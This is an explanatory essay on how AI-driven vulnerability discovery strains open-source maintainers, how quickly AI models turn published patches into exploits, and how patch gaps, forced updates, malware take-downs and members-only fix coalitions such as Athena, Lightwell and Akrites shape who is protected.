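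In October Anthropic responded to its own backlog by letting projects skip the outside check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans a project for free and sends the results straight to its maintainers. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a trial, professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 ready to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can confirm the flaw at once.

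OSS Scanner moves the checking from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers, who are mostly unpaid by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A project that is behind on those reports has little to gain from joining.

A finder can instead do more of the checking itself. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen, whose small scanning effort sends maintainers a reproducible proof with every report, says projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Those findings cover 15 projects, and the average of eight per project is about the same as Anthropic's, but the repair rate is far higher. Because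 the sample is small and the figure is Cornelißen's own, it proves little about what would happen at Anthropic's scale, where careful checking has run short.

### Owners who fix their own code

Organizations that scan their own software have repaired it much faster than open-source maintainers have. Shortly before the May count, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, compared with the 97 that open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that was weaker at finding flaws than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic did not say how serious the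 2,100 flaws were or how many the customers had found in total, so the share they fixed is unknown.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Firefox is open source, so open code does not in itself make repair slow. Mozilla's engineers know the browser and have the authority to change it, and anyone who updates Firefox benefits from their work. Mozilla is therefore the strongest example in favor of limiting defensive AI to a few holders, provided that they include the people who maintain the shared code.

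The record is incomplete for most Glasswing partners. In the first weeks, they found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in total. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed, but it mentions signs of faster repair, including a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches.

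The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, falls between Mozilla and an unrelated volunteer team. It had access to Claude Mythos 5 through Glasswing and knew which projects owned which code. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes scans of 230 repositories in three days in August. Central access made the search quick, but the foundation then passed the findings to the individual projects, which had to fix their own flaws and were still doing so when it published the account.

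### Supplying patches as well as reports

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help maintainers, who are short of time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program that combines AI-assisted research with expert review. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, sorts through the model's findings, and writes fixes. At the launch, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) listed 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 51 public issues, of which maintainers had closed 19 with a fix. Other reports had gone through private channels.

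The program's later running tally covers 72 codebases. Trail of Bits engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches, or 70 percent, and the other 207 were still open. Maintainers had therefore merged fixes for 23 percent of the reported issues, about twice the share in Anthropic's November count. The comparison is rough because Patch the Planet works with maintainers who applied for help, and who are therefore more likely to answer. Outsiders can inspect much of the work, because Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists individual faults with their severity and whether a patch exists.

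One engineer-week for each of the 680 projects in Anthropic's November count would take about 13 years of one person's work, a small expense for an AI company. But two-thirds of the issues in Patch the Planet's tally still had no patch, so a week per project is not enough to fix everything. Writing a fix also takes care, because a patch for one flaw can break something else. Trail of Bits has released tools to help engineers check AI-written patches for this problem.

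Less is publicly known about the results of Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the fund in August, with $35 million for groups that patch open-source software, automate that work, or try designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic promised a few large pilot grants and said details of the first recipients would follow. The announcement reported no completed repairs, and Anthropic's November counts do not show how many patches, if any, the fund paid for.

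The $35 million is in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to sort reports or draft patches, which would help a project that has someone to review the drafts, but they can't pay for that person's time. Cash has been scarcer. Anthropic says it gave $4 million directly to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, which has also supported joint repair efforts such as Akrites. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers handle the surge in reports. Brundage proposes a public budget for open-source flaws that is 40 times the value of Anthropic's fund.

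### Would general release help more?

The 2,100 patches in three weeks suggest that Anthropic should release its strongest models to everyone so that owners can repair their own code. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities, though it wanted stronger safeguards before a general release.

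The argument is strong for private code, leaving aside what attackers could do with the same model. Few outsiders can read the code, so the owner is unlikely to receive many reports of the same flaw. The owner also has the authority and a reason to fix what the scan finds.

Open-source code is different, because anyone can scan it and send in the results. Suppose a library has 20 flaws that a certain model can find, and each report takes an hour to check. If the maintainers run the model themselves, checking takes 20 hours. If 50 users run the same model and report the same 20 flaws, the maintainers receive 1,000 reports. Even if they can recognize each repeat in six minutes, checking takes 118 hours and reveals no additional flaws. Users with independent models would find some new flaws, but the number of repeats would still grow with every user who reports.

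Maintainers already describe something like this. One participant in Patch the Planet wrote that "countless people" had run AI audits on the project and reported every nitpick they could find. The program's engineers then used one of OpenAI's specialized security models and found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but this one fits the complaints from curl. The case also suggests that many people searching with ordinary tools can use up maintainers' attention while missing flaws that an expert with a stronger model would catch.

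Limiting defensive AI to a few holders does not prevent duplicate reports either. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries in its ledger as duplicates. Anthropic uses that label when a flaw matches another of its own findings, so the rise in duplicates does not show, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in early October it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. In November it counted 3,225 direct reports, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. As many as a third of the unchecked reports may therefore have been repeats or mistakes, all from one company. A single holder is best placed to remove repeats before sending reports, but Anthropic removed them only after many had reached maintainers.

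Restricting Mythos also did not keep weaker models from flooding maintainers with reports, since the reports that Axios described came before Glasswing. General release would add stronger reports to that flow, but it would also let maintainers scan new code before publishing it, as many Glasswing partners now do, and catch flaws before anyone could report them. Maintainers could get this benefit without a general release if they were given early access, though those with the longest backlogs would still need help writing and reviewing patches.

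## Whom does a published patch protect, and whom does it expose?

A published patch protects the machines that install it. It can put all the others in more danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw those machines still have. This added danger lasts from the patch's publication until a machine installs it, a period security engineers call the patch gap.

Even careful owners control only part of this delay. When FFmpeg's maintainers released their repair, someone whose video editor contained FFmpeg had to wait for the editor's developer to adopt the new version. Firefox users also wait, because Mozilla adds a fix to the browser's public source code before it ships the updated browser. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found a median of 19 days between the two steps for 18 fixes, which they consider fast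 for the industry.

A long delay between a patch's release and its installation used to be less dangerous, because few people could work backward from a patch to an attack, and it took them a while. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws that the security firm Mandiant analyzed in 2020. An organization that updated its machines every two weeks was usually protected in time.

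### From patch to exploit in an hour

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much AI models shorten that time. They gave six Claude models the 18 Firefox fixes, along with copies of the affected component from before and after each fix. The models had no internet access and could not see Mozilla's private bug reports. An exploit counted only if it took control of the old version and failed on the new one.

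Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 18 flaws. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, built two.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview again produced eight full exploits, at an average of about $2,000 each, and the other models produced none.

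Even if an exploit takes only an hour to develop, an attack takes longer. The Firefox test used one component on its own, so attacking the whole browser would take more work. The Windows flaws were all useful only to someone who already had a limited account on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the model shortened exploit development, which used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts.

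The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview located and triggered 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for at least one. Triggering a flaw only crashes the machine, so the ratings may still help predict which flaws are hard to exploit. But they were designed with human attackers in mind, and an owner who postpones every low-rated update is now taking a bigger risk.

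Mythos Preview's lead over the other models is a reason to restrict it, since attackers with eight exploits can do more harm than attackers with two. The lead may not last long, since the number of Firefox flaws that Anthropic's models could trigger rose from 2 to 11 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* adds that other companies' models and open-source ones probably have similar abilities. Restricting the strongest model gives owners more time to update, but only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

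Xiao and colleagues compared these times with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's enrolled machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the machines received the update.

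Some of that delay is deliberate. A faulty update can break every machine that installs it, so administrators try each update on a few machines first. An older copy of Microsoft's *Windows update policies* lists a deadline of zero days for the test group and five days, plus a two-day grace period, for the broadest group. Shortening these periods would reduce the risk of attack but leave less time to notice a bad update.

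### A thousand machines

Suppose an organization has 1,000 machines. It updates 900 of them on day 7 and the other 100, which are harder to reach, on day 30. If machine i installs the patch on day uᵢ and attackers have a working exploit on day a, the total exposure in machine-days is

E = Σ max(0, uᵢ − a)

The result depends heavily on when the exploit appears:

| | Exploit on day 14 | Exploit on day 1 |
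|---|---|---|
| 900 machines updated on day 7 | 0 | 5,400 |
| 100 machines updated on day 30 | 1,600 | 2,900 |
| All machines | 1,600 | 8,300 |

If an exploit takes two weeks to develop, updating on day 7 protects a machine as well as updating on day 1, so an owner gains nothing by hiring more staff to finish sooner. If the exploit takes one day, each further day of delay adds a day of exposure, and the same owner could avoid up to six days of exposure on each of the 900 machines by updating sooner. The difference in exposure between a prompt machine and a slow one also grows, from 16 days to 23.

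Machine-days probably understate the change. Suppose attackers have a 20 percent chance of breaking into any exposed machine on a given day. They would break into about 97 of the 1,000 machines if they had an exploit on day 14, and about 764 if they had one on day 1. That is nearly eight times as many machines, although the exposure is only about five times as great. Most of the additional break-ins would be on machines that the organization updated within a week, which was good practice until recently, but installing the patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

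As attackers get faster, the benefit of a free patch depends more on how quickly each user can install it. An organization that knows what software it runs and has someone on duty to restart the servers can install the patch the same day. One that relies on a part-time technician may be attacked before it installs the patch. A powerful model of its own would help the second organization only if the model could also do the technician's job and had permission to restart machines that people are using.

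Some users can't update quickly, however capable they are. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. For these machines, they favor preventing flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Preventing flaws also leaves attackers with fewer patches to study.

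### WordPress, July 2026

A month after the Anthropic study, attackers quickly made use of a real patch for WordPress, the free software that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Searchlight Cyber had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over a standard WordPress site without a password, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). WordPress released the fix on Friday, July 17.

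University of Texas at Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attacks began about 90 minutes later. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) provides the best evidence that the fix itself triggered them. ELLIO's decoy servers, which record what attackers try, received no requests to the affected part of WordPress in the ten days before the release. The first arrived the morning after the release, and on July 19 there were 7,214 sessions. Searchlight Cyber did not publish its detailed explanation until July 20.

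AI seems to have helped both attackers and defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* that attackers used it to develop an exploit for the flaw within hours, though nobody has measured how much time it saved them. The founder of the training company PentesterLab (2026) argues that reading a patch now takes almost no effort with a model. Maintainers sometimes hid a security fix among thousands of lines of unrelated changes, expecting people to give up looking, but a model will keep reading. The founder also argues that AI helps maintainers write and release fixes faster. In this case the maintainers released a fix before the attacks began, but doing so exposed every site that had not yet installed it.

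Keeping the fix secret would also have been risky, because someone else could have found the flaw as Searchlight Cyber did. Some projects compromise by giving selected parties the fix early under embargo. WordPress instead tried to remove the patch gap by turning on forced automatic updates, so that sites would install the new version without waiting for their owners.

### Updates that install themselves

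The forced updates appear to have worked for most sites. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts against the company's paying customers, who are a small part of its user base. Wordfence nevertheless expects that the large majority of WordPress sites are no longer vulnerable, because few versions had the flaw and WordPress forced the update. This is an estimate rather than a count of safe sites, but a firewall company has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

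Hosting companies can also install fixes for their customers. WordPress VIP (2026), which hosts sites for large organizations, told customers that they did not need to do anything and patched every site, regardless of its budget or its owner's skill. This is an exception to the conclusion from the thousand machines, because a user's own capacity matters much less when a supplier can install the fix.

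A patch that owners must install themselves may not protect those who see no sign that anything is wrong. In May, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Burst Statistics, a WordPress add-on that counts visitors. Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours* notes that the add-on kept working normally on vulnerable sites and that administrators may not watch closely for updates to such tools.

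Automatic updates also miss some machines. University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned that two of the university's hosting services would not install the July fix automatically. The University of Texas describes department and conference websites that students set up years ago before graduating, often on servers missing from any inventory. An automatic update also covers only its own program. WordPress depends on PHP, another piece of free software, and Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that more than 70 percent of the WordPress sites it could reach ran outdated versions of PHP.

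Owners who could not update at once needed other protection, but not all of them could get it at the same time. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), the company gave its paying customers a firewall rule against the attack on July 17, while users of its free version had to wait until August 16.

A government can instead order owners to update. On July 21, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under attack and gave federal agencies three days to fix the more urgent one. The deadline was short by government standards, but it fell five days after the attacks on ELLIO's decoys peaked.

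To install the fix, WordPress needed a working connection to each site and the owner's permission to use it. AI was not the scarce input, since the update system had existed for years. Owners who leave automatic updates on have given permission in advance, and the less they have to think about it, the better it works. Permission is more doubtful for owners who had turned updates off. *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (2026), from the Spanish web publication TIC's en la Web, describes clients in that position waking up to find the new version installed, and calls the forced update necessary but opaque. This is one person's account, but it shows why someone might object to an update that probably saved their site.

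A supplier that can update machines automatically can do a great deal of damage if it makes a mistake or if attackers take over its update system. Large organizations often decide for themselves when to install updates. Under Autopatch, Microsoft lets administrators choose how long to defer updates and when to restart machines. Deferring an update gives them time to test it but leaves machines unpatched for longer. Automatic updating can spread protection widely while concentrating control over the machines in a few companies, even if those companies have no advanced AI.

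### Cleaning machines from outside

Installing an update does not remove an intruder who has already broken in, and the University of Texas warned site owners to check for unfamiliar administrator accounts even after patching. Owners who never notice the break-in will not check. In a few cases, police have removed malware themselves, using the connection the attackers had set up.

In March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The hackers had left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft and others released patches and detection tools, and owners cleaned thousands of servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. On April 13 the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed the remaining web shells of one early hacking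 group. The FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete the shell.

The operation did not patch the servers, so the hackers could get back in through the same flaw, and it did not look for other malware they might have installed. Owners still had to do both. In a later notice, the FBI said only that it had cleaned as many systems as it could. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stressed that the FBI acted before telling the owners or getting their consent. It tried to notify them by email afterward.

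The FBI could do this because it had a court's authority, which NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) traces to a 2016 change in Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The change was meant to help clean up botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control.

The removal of PlugX, which ended in January 2025, was larger and took much longer. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used this malware to steal information from computers since at least 2014, and most owners of infected computers did not know it was there. The French security company Sekoia had found that the malware would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect anything else on a computer or collect the computer's contents. According to the Justice Department, the FBI then deleted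 PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants, the first from August 2024.

Sekoia and its partners set up a legal framework and then ran the same kind of clean-up in ten countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that they sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses, or almost 11 per address. One address can serve many machines or need several attempts, so we can't tell from either number how many computers they cleaned.

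Judging by the dates, AI would probably not have sped this up much. Courthouse News reports that Sekoia discovered the server controlling the malware in September 2023 and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The US clean-up began with the first American warrant a month later, 11 months after the discovery. AI might have shortened the testing, but a court would still have had to issue the warrant. Public accounts do not separate the time spent on testing from the time spent on legal work.

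Courts have also allowed the FBI to change settings on people's devices. When Russian military intelligence was using a network of hijacked routers for espionage, the Justice Department deleted malicious files from the routers and then changed their firewall rules to block remote management. Many owners had never replaced the default password, so the routers would have remained vulnerable if the department had only deleted the files. Owners could reverse the change once they had secured their devices.

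In November 2026, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the removal of malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked WordPress sites. Since 2018, criminals had used Gootloader to infect at least 25,000 computers and had sold ransomware gangs access. At least 44 American victims lost about $28.8 million. Cleaning the servers removed a source of new infections but did not clean the infected computers, whose owners had to rely on notices and help arranged through their internet providers. The main beneficiaries may be later visitors to the hijacked sites, who did not have to consent to anything.

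### When owners have to clean up themselves

Conficker shows how long infections can last when patching is left to owners. The worm began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, although Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it used. In January 2009, a third of Windows machines still lacked the patch. Conficker also turned off Windows updates on the machines it infected, so those machines might never receive a late automatic update.

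Security companies and researchers soon took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This mostly cut the attackers off and created a record of which machines were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses almost six years of these records to compare clean-up in 62 countries. Because the attackers had abandoned the worm, the numbers mostly reflect what defenders and owners did.

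In each country the number of infected machines rose to a peak and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. Asghari and colleagues described the decline as

N(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t_P the week of the peak, and γ the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which works out to a decline of 37 percent a year. At that rate it takes about a year and a half to halve the number of infected machines and almost five years to get rid of 90 percent of them. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than people replaced the old versions of Windows it infected.

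Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found that the centers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. Because so few countries had such centers, the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, in which case the result would reflect their priorities more than whether such centers can work.

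Ignoring Conficker was probably a mistake. About 15 percent of the internet addresses where the researchers saw GameoverZeus, a newer and more harmful infection, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap is uncertain because computers can share addresses and addresses can change. A day-by-day comparison found a 6 percent overlap, which is still far more than one would expect by chance.

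Software piracy predicted the size of the outbreak much better than the national centers predicted the clean-up. Among users of vulnerable Windows versions, countries with high piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections at the peak as countries with low piracy and the same level of digital development. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies turned off automatic updates because they feared Microsoft would disable their software, even though Microsoft said it would give them security updates for free.

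Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-up without the user's involvement were among the strongest tools available, and that suppliers should turn security updates on by default, including for unlicensed copies. The correlation between piracy and infection does not prove this, since piracy may go along with other habits that spread malware. But reports from two North American internet providers also support this conclusion. Both had notified customers about Conficker, but some repeatedly ignored the notices and others were soon reinfected. These customers weren't calling a help line, so using AI to make one cheaper to run would not have reached them.

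### Paying to protect other networks

Internet providers paid for these clean-up efforts, while much of the benefit went to people whom the infected machines might have attacked. Source address validation, in which a provider checks that the traffic leaving its network carries return addresses that belong there, is an even clearer case. It can stop the provider's own customers from launching a common type of attack, in which someone sends requests to many servers with a forged return address so that the replies all go to a victim and overwhelm the victim's connection.

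The check does almost nothing for the provider that makes it, because forged traffic from other networks can still reach its customers. The provider pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit, like a firm that pays alone for a fix to a shared library. A hospital that installs a patch at least protects itself, so it has some reason to bear the cost.

Partial adoption still helps because it leaves attackers fewer networks from which to send traffic with forged addresses. But attackers can use a network that doesn't check for forged addresses against victims anywhere, including the customers of providers that paid for the check.

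None of this requires advanced AI, because the equipment only has to compare an address with a list. The provider owns the equipment and needs no warrant. Consent is rarely a problem either, although a strict check could block legitimate traffic from a customer who buys service from two providers and uses either one's addresses. The provider has no reason to pay for the check, however. Liability of the kind Varian describes could give it one, but a country can impose it only on its own providers, and attackers can send forged traffic from other countries.

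## Can a shared fix be turned into a members-only good?

People who write a software fix can use contracts and timing to limit who gets it. They can sell it by subscription, give it to selected users first, or refuse it to anyone with an unlicensed copy. In 2026 several groups began restricting fixes for open-source flaws found with AI, arguing that publishing a fix also informs attackers. Software vendors had restricted security updates long before that, mostly for money.

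### Paying for updates and logs

Microsoft ended free security updates for most editions of Windows 10 in October 2025 but kept writing them for customers who paid. Businesses could buy a first year of updates for $61 per computer, and the price would double in each of the next two years. Home users could get one more year for $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. Microsoft dropped the backup condition in most of Europe. Since Microsoft was writing the updates for businesses anyway, supplying them to one more home computer would have cost it almost nothing. But the fee helped pay for maintaining an old system and gave people a reason to move to a newer one.

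A vendor can quickly make a members-only fix available to everyone. When the WannaCry attack spread in May 2017, free support for Windows XP had ended three years earlier, and only customers with special contracts still received fixes for it. Microsoft released the relevant fix to everyone after the attack had begun.

Vendors can also charge for the records that reveal a break-in. In May and June 2023, hackers based in China read email that Microsoft hosted for more than 20 organizations, including the US State Department. The department noticed because it paid for a premium license, whose logs recorded when someone opened a message. Customers with cheaper licenses had no such record. That July, after criticism and talks with the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft said it would give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra charge and keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90.

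### When refusing patches pays

Refusing patches to people with unlicensed copies can backfire on a vendor, because those people's infected machines may attack its paying customers. August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, modeled when refusing is still profitable. In their model, people buy the program, pirate it or go without, and users then decide whether to install patches. Pirates risk a penalty. Each unpatched machine raises the risk to every other unpatched machine, licensed or not.

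Refusing to patch pirated copies makes them more dangerous to use, so some pirates become customers. It also makes the program more dangerous for licensed users who don't patch, so they will pay less for it.

Suppose 100 businesses each value a program at 100 and would never pirate it. Testing and installing patches would cost each business 50. There are also 100 home users who each value the program at 60, can patch it for 5, and would lose 10 on average to penalties if they pirated it. Each unpatched user expects to lose 0.2 for every unpatched machine.

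If pirates can get patches, they install them, and only the 100 businesses remain unpatched. Each business expects to lose 20, so the vendor can charge 80 and earns 8,000. If the vendor refuses patches to pirates, 200 machines are unpatched and each business expects to lose 40, so the vendor can charge only 60 and earns 6,000. Cutting the price enough to get the pirates to buy would bring in even less.

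Now the danger is twice as high, at 0.4 per unpatched machine. If everyone can get patches, the businesses expect to lose 40 each, and the vendor earns 6,000. If pirates can't get patches, a pirate expects to lose at least 40 to attacks and 10 to penalties, so he comes out at most 10 ahead. If the vendor charges 44, a home user who buys the program and patches it comes out 11 ahead. All 200 users buy, and the vendor earns 8,800.

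August and Tunca likewise found that restricting patches is best for the vendor when the security risk is high and enforcement against piracy is weak, or when many people are inclined to pirate. When few people are inclined to pirate, restricting patches is best only if enforcement is strong. If patching is cheap enough, the vendor earns most by letting everyone patch. In the example, businesses that could patch for 5 would pay 95 for the program whether or not pirates got patches, so the vendor would gain nothing by refusing patches to pirates. Automatic updates make patching cheaper, which weakens the commercial reason for exclusion.

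Exclusion can also remove a vendor's reason to invest in security. In the model's example, the vendor earns more from the dangerous program (8,800) than from the safer one (8,000). August and Tunca found that a vendor can restrict patches instead of investing in security, and that this can greatly reduce welfare. But they also found that when enforcement against piracy is strong, restricting patches to licensed users can be better for society than giving them to everyone.

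### Athena, Lightwell and Akrites

A fix to open-source software can still be restricted to members. An open-source license lets anyone use and change the published code, but it does not require someone who writes a fix to publish it straight away. Under the GPL, one of the stricter licenses, a company that distributes a changed program has to offer the source code to those who receive it, and they may pass it on. A seller who wants to keep a fix among subscribers therefore needs a secrecy agreement, or customers who do not want to risk losing their subscriptions.

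In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five projects and coalitions announced within about two months in mid-2026 to deal with the surge of flaws AI was finding in open-source code. Three of them (Athena, Lightwell and Akrites) differ in who gets a fix first.

The security company Chainguard launched Athena in June, with members including JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare. Members send in flaws they have found, and Chainguard removes duplicates and prepares fixes. *Security and Vendor response*, Saini's analysis for the industry group OpenUK, notes that many of the findings come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programs. Each submitter decides what to share, with whom, and how long to keep it secret, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*.

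Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* gives the terms as of late November. Members can use private, repaired versions of the affected software for 30 days before disclosure. On disclosure day, all customers of Chainguard Libraries, the company's collection of packages, get the same patches. If the flaw is in the current version of a program, the fix goes to the original project through Akrites. If only older versions have the flaw, Chainguard publishes patch files for everyone on disclosure day.

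Athena also gives details to security and network companies before disclosure, so they can block attacks on machines that still lack the patch. Chainguard says this will protect organizations such as a regional hospital with one IT person and no security team, without any action on their part. That works only if one of those companies already protects the hospital's traffic or computers.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell Lightwell as an annual subscription. Many businesses run old versions of open-source libraries because upgrading could break other software. Lightwell uses AI and human engineers to adapt fixes to those old versions, a process called backporting. Its basic tier, Lightwell Network, became available in July. The higher tier, Clearinghouse, lets customers submit flaws and request fixes under embargo. Red Hat limited Clearinghouse to financial services at launch.

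The companies opened Clearinghouse more widely on October 6. *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) reported that any enterprise could sign up and that customers get notice of flaws before they become public. Access may be narrower, since Red Hat's *Lightwell* still described the tier in mid-November as "selective" and meant for eligible organizations.

IBM (2026) reports that Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries by October. IBM says it contributes "applicable" fixes to the original projects while keeping embargo protections for Clearinghouse participants. In August, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nongovernmental organizations and think tanks in the United States. The offer shows that a seller can easily relax exclusion when the product is non-rival, but IBM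 and Red Hat still choose who qualifies.

How much Lightwell's exclusion hurts outsiders depends on the kind of fix. If the current version of a library is already safe, non-subscribers lose nothing from a members-only backport that nobody else would have written, and they can still upgrade. But if the current version has an undisclosed flaw, they have no safe version to move to until the fix is public.

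The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites in June to coordinate repairs confidentially. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Chainguard. The foundation says fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms" (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member supplies one to ten engineers and pays for one of three tiers of benefits.

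A shared Akrites team receives reports, removes duplicates and works on patches with the maintainers. Perron (2026), the team's director, told a security mailing list in August that Akrites would normally have a patch ready before disclosing a flaw, and would use projects' existing channels. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will step in as "maintainer of last resort". When someone on the list said they had heard that it would also do this to projects that were merely slow, Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that it would not.

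| Arrangement | Who gets a fix, and when | What returns to the original project |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | Members, up to 30 days before disclosure; other Chainguard Libraries customers on disclosure day | Fixes for current versions, through Akrites |
| Lightwell Network | Annual subscribers, as fixes become available | Applicable fixes, for maintainers to review |
| Lightwell Clearinghouse | Eligible subscribers, with early notice and the option of an embargo | Applicable fixes, subject to the embargo |
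| Akrites | Everyone, once the original project releases the fix | All fixes, on the maintainers' terms |

Akrites comes closest to producing a public good, but it has the shortest track record. It planned to start accepting automated reports in September, and in late November Chainguard still described the Akrites response team as "spinning up". Akrites has promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, which might mean giving some of them the patches early.

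### Who gains from an embargo

Keeping a flaw secret while someone writes the fix is fairly uncontroversial. Without that secrecy, a flaw can become public before it is fixed. In October 2026, six Linux flaws became public, one of them with a working exploit and no merged fix (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). The dispute is mainly about keeping a flaw secret after a fix exists, so that some people can install the fix before others know about it.

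The case for limiting a fix to members is that attackers can use AI to turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from its founders, says that an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package is in effect a weapon, and promises to measure success by how many patches people install instead of how many Akrites publishes.

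Suppose members of a coalition own 200 of 1,000 machines. Every owner needs seven days to install a fix, and attackers need one day after publication to build an exploit. If the coalition publishes the fix at once, every machine is exposed for six days, a total of 6,000 machine-days. If it gives its members a 30-day head start, they are safe before publication and only the other 800 machines are exposed, for a total of 4,800 machine-days. The members gain, and the outsiders are no worse off as long as the secret is kept until publication.

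But suppose that on day 10 an attacker finds the flaw independently, starts using it, and nobody notices. The outsiders remain exposed for 27 days, until they install the fix on day 37. Across their 800 machines, that is 21,600 machine-days. With these numbers, the embargo does more harm than good on average if the chance of such a discovery is above about 7 percent.

If the coalition instead notices the attack on day 10 and publishes immediately, the outsiders are exposed for seven days, or 5,600 machine-days. That is slightly better than publishing at the start. A long embargo is therefore much easier to justify if someone is watching for attacks and the members have agreed to end it as soon as one appears.

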